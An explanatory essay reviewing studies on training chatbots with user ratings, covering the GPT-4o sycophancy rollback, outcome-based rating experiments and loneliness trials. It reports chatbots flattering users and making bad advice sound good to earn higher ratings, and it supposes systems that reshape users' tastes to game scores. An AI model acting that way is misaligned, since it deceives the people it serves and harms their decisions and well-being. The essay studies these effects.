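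OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company began withdrawing the update within days and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call". OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

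The thumbs ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company gave no figures on how users felt days or weeks later. The episode suggests that training on immediate approval can reward flattery, but we can't tell from it whether training on later reports would have prevented the problem.

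### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why immediate ratings mislead. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating either by giving good advice or by making bad advice sound good.

Their remedy is to simulate the outcome before asking for a rating. For instance, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution learns whether the one she bought has it before she rates the chatbot. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises its rating.

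Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using another language model to play the customers and judge the service. They then ran a study with 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 when they made their decision and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the product didn't meet the buyer's needs and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

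| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots similar ratings for immediate satisfaction. These ratings correlated with the quality of people's decisions when the chatbot had been trained on outcomes, but not significantly when it had been trained on immediate ratings. A question that works well in a survey may become much less informative once a company trains a system to score well on it.

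This is strong evidence for waiting until the outcome is known, at least when a simple fact determines whether the advice was good. But "afterwards" was only minutes later, and nobody took a television home. The score measures success at an assigned goal, not experienced utility. It would also be much harder to simulate how a person will feel a year after leaving her husband on a chatbot's advice.

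### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Talking to a chatbot can also be an experience in its own right, as well as a way to get advice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to a chatbot regularly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make versions that behaved in ways ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

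After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, people's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

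On these measures, desire grew while enjoyment fell, but neither change was large. The warm versions lost only about 3 points of engagement over the month. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something they don't crave. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but 45 per cent as coming to want and like it more.

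The warm versions briefly improved people's mood but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. A moderately warm version scored highest for both engagement and attachment. Training on enjoyment ratings might therefore produce much the same chatbot as training on people's desire to come back.

### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Flattery gives a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. People with a flattering chatbot felt better after each session than those with a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.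 In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Choices and session ratings both favoured flattery, and the drawback appeared only when the researchers asked about people's social interactions outside the sessions.

A much larger French trial, reported by Fréget, Reshef and Senik in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found wider harm. People asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot for 28 days became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than a control group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that those in the chatbot group rated the conversations as enjoyable. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends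 and family. Because the researchers asked them to have these conversations, the results may not apply to people who seek them out.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse, paying 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Someone rating ChatGPT's answer about a spreadsheet is unlikely to consider the conversation she would otherwise have had with a colleague.

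Other trials found no harm, or some benefit. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation for four weeks and found no significant differences in loneliness or dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness and was less habit-forming than word games. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a chatbot designed to support students' mental health slightly reduced their loneliness and increased their sense of belonging.

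The findings may differ partly because researchers ask about loneliness at different times. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot, and also when they talked to one daily for a week. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week student trial in which texting another student reduced loneliness, while a chatbot eased negative mood but not loneliness.

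Longer studies are less reassuring, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Hedrih (2026) reports on another year-long study, which found that lonely people turned to chatbots and that this might have made them lonelier.

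### How training on reports can fail

The best-documented problem is that some harms appear only after the survey. If a company had surveyed the French participants after each conversation, it would have concluded that the chatbot was doing well. Asking them a month later whether the conversations had been good for them might not have helped much, because a person can't observe how lonely she would have been without the chatbot. The researchers could detect the harm because they had a control group. Even a good survey can miss an effect if it comes too early. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but the difference became significant only at the later follow-up.

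A system may also change how people rate things. The shopping chatbot did this by raising expectations, and flattery may do it by changing what people compare their friends with. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt less understood by the AI than by people in their lives, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 with the flattering one. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in social satisfaction. Their friendships may have become less rewarding, or they may have started rating them more harshly. A recommender could in principle exploit the same effect by showing someone dull videos for a month so that she gives a mediocre one 8 out of 10, though this is conjecture.

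Steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy is harder to classify as a failure. Suppose a woman loves documentaries and gives the few good ones on an app an average rating of 5. After months of short comic clips, she loses interest in documentaries and rates the clips 8. If she enjoys her evenings more, her experienced utility has gone up, though her earlier self might have been appalled. Kirk and colleagues provide evidence that using a chatbot can change what people later want from one. But they designed the warm versions of the chatbot themselves, so it remains conjecture that a system trained on reports would learn to change people's tastes to get better ratings.

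It is also conjecture that a chatbot would learn to polish the ending of a conversation, although the colonoscopy trial makes it plausible. How much this would raise its ratings depends on how people form them. Suppose someone feels +2 during each of the first four minutes and +6 during a fifth minute of compliments. The fifth minute raises the peak-end average from 2 to 6, but it raises the average of all the minutes only from 2 to 2.8. Since plain averages predict people's evaluations about as well as peaks and endings do, polishing the ending may raise ratings less than the peak-end rule suggests. Collecting ratings during the conversation would reduce the effect further.

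### A fair comparison

None of these studies directly compares training on choices with training on experience. Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets that people had already rated, and Liang and colleagues compared ratings from before and after an outcome. The chatbot trials tested personalities that researchers had designed, or compared using AI with not using it.

A fair test would train three versions of the same chatbot: one on what people choose, one on their ratings after each conversation, and one on the moods they report at random times over the following days. Each version should get the same amount of feedback. Choices are much cheaper to collect, so a second test could give each version the same budget instead. Researchers would then randomly assign new users to one of the three versions or to the original chatbot.

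The version trained on choices should also learn from choices people have thought about. Whether someone sends another message at midnight mostly reflects what she wants at midnight. The researchers could instead let people try several chatbots and decide on Sunday which one to use for the coming week. If training on those decisions produced a much better chatbot than training on midnight messages, the problem would be impulsive choices rather than choices in general.

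To judge the results, the researchers should measure:

- mood at random times, including on days when people don't use the chatbot;
- loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people;
- progress towards goals that people named before the trial;
- ratings of things that stay the same, such as the darkness of a circle, to detect changes in how people use the scale;
- which version people choose after trying the others and seeing their own records.

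They should repeat these measurements several months later. Mood reports alone wouldn't be a fair test, since one version would have been trained on them and might have learned to raise the reported scores without improving how people feel. Reports from friends and records of how people spend their time would help detect this.

The effects are likely to be small, so the trial would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 across all four, which is about half the size of the French trial. The researchers should also say beforehand which outcome matters most, because people might feel best with one version and still choose another after seeing their own records.
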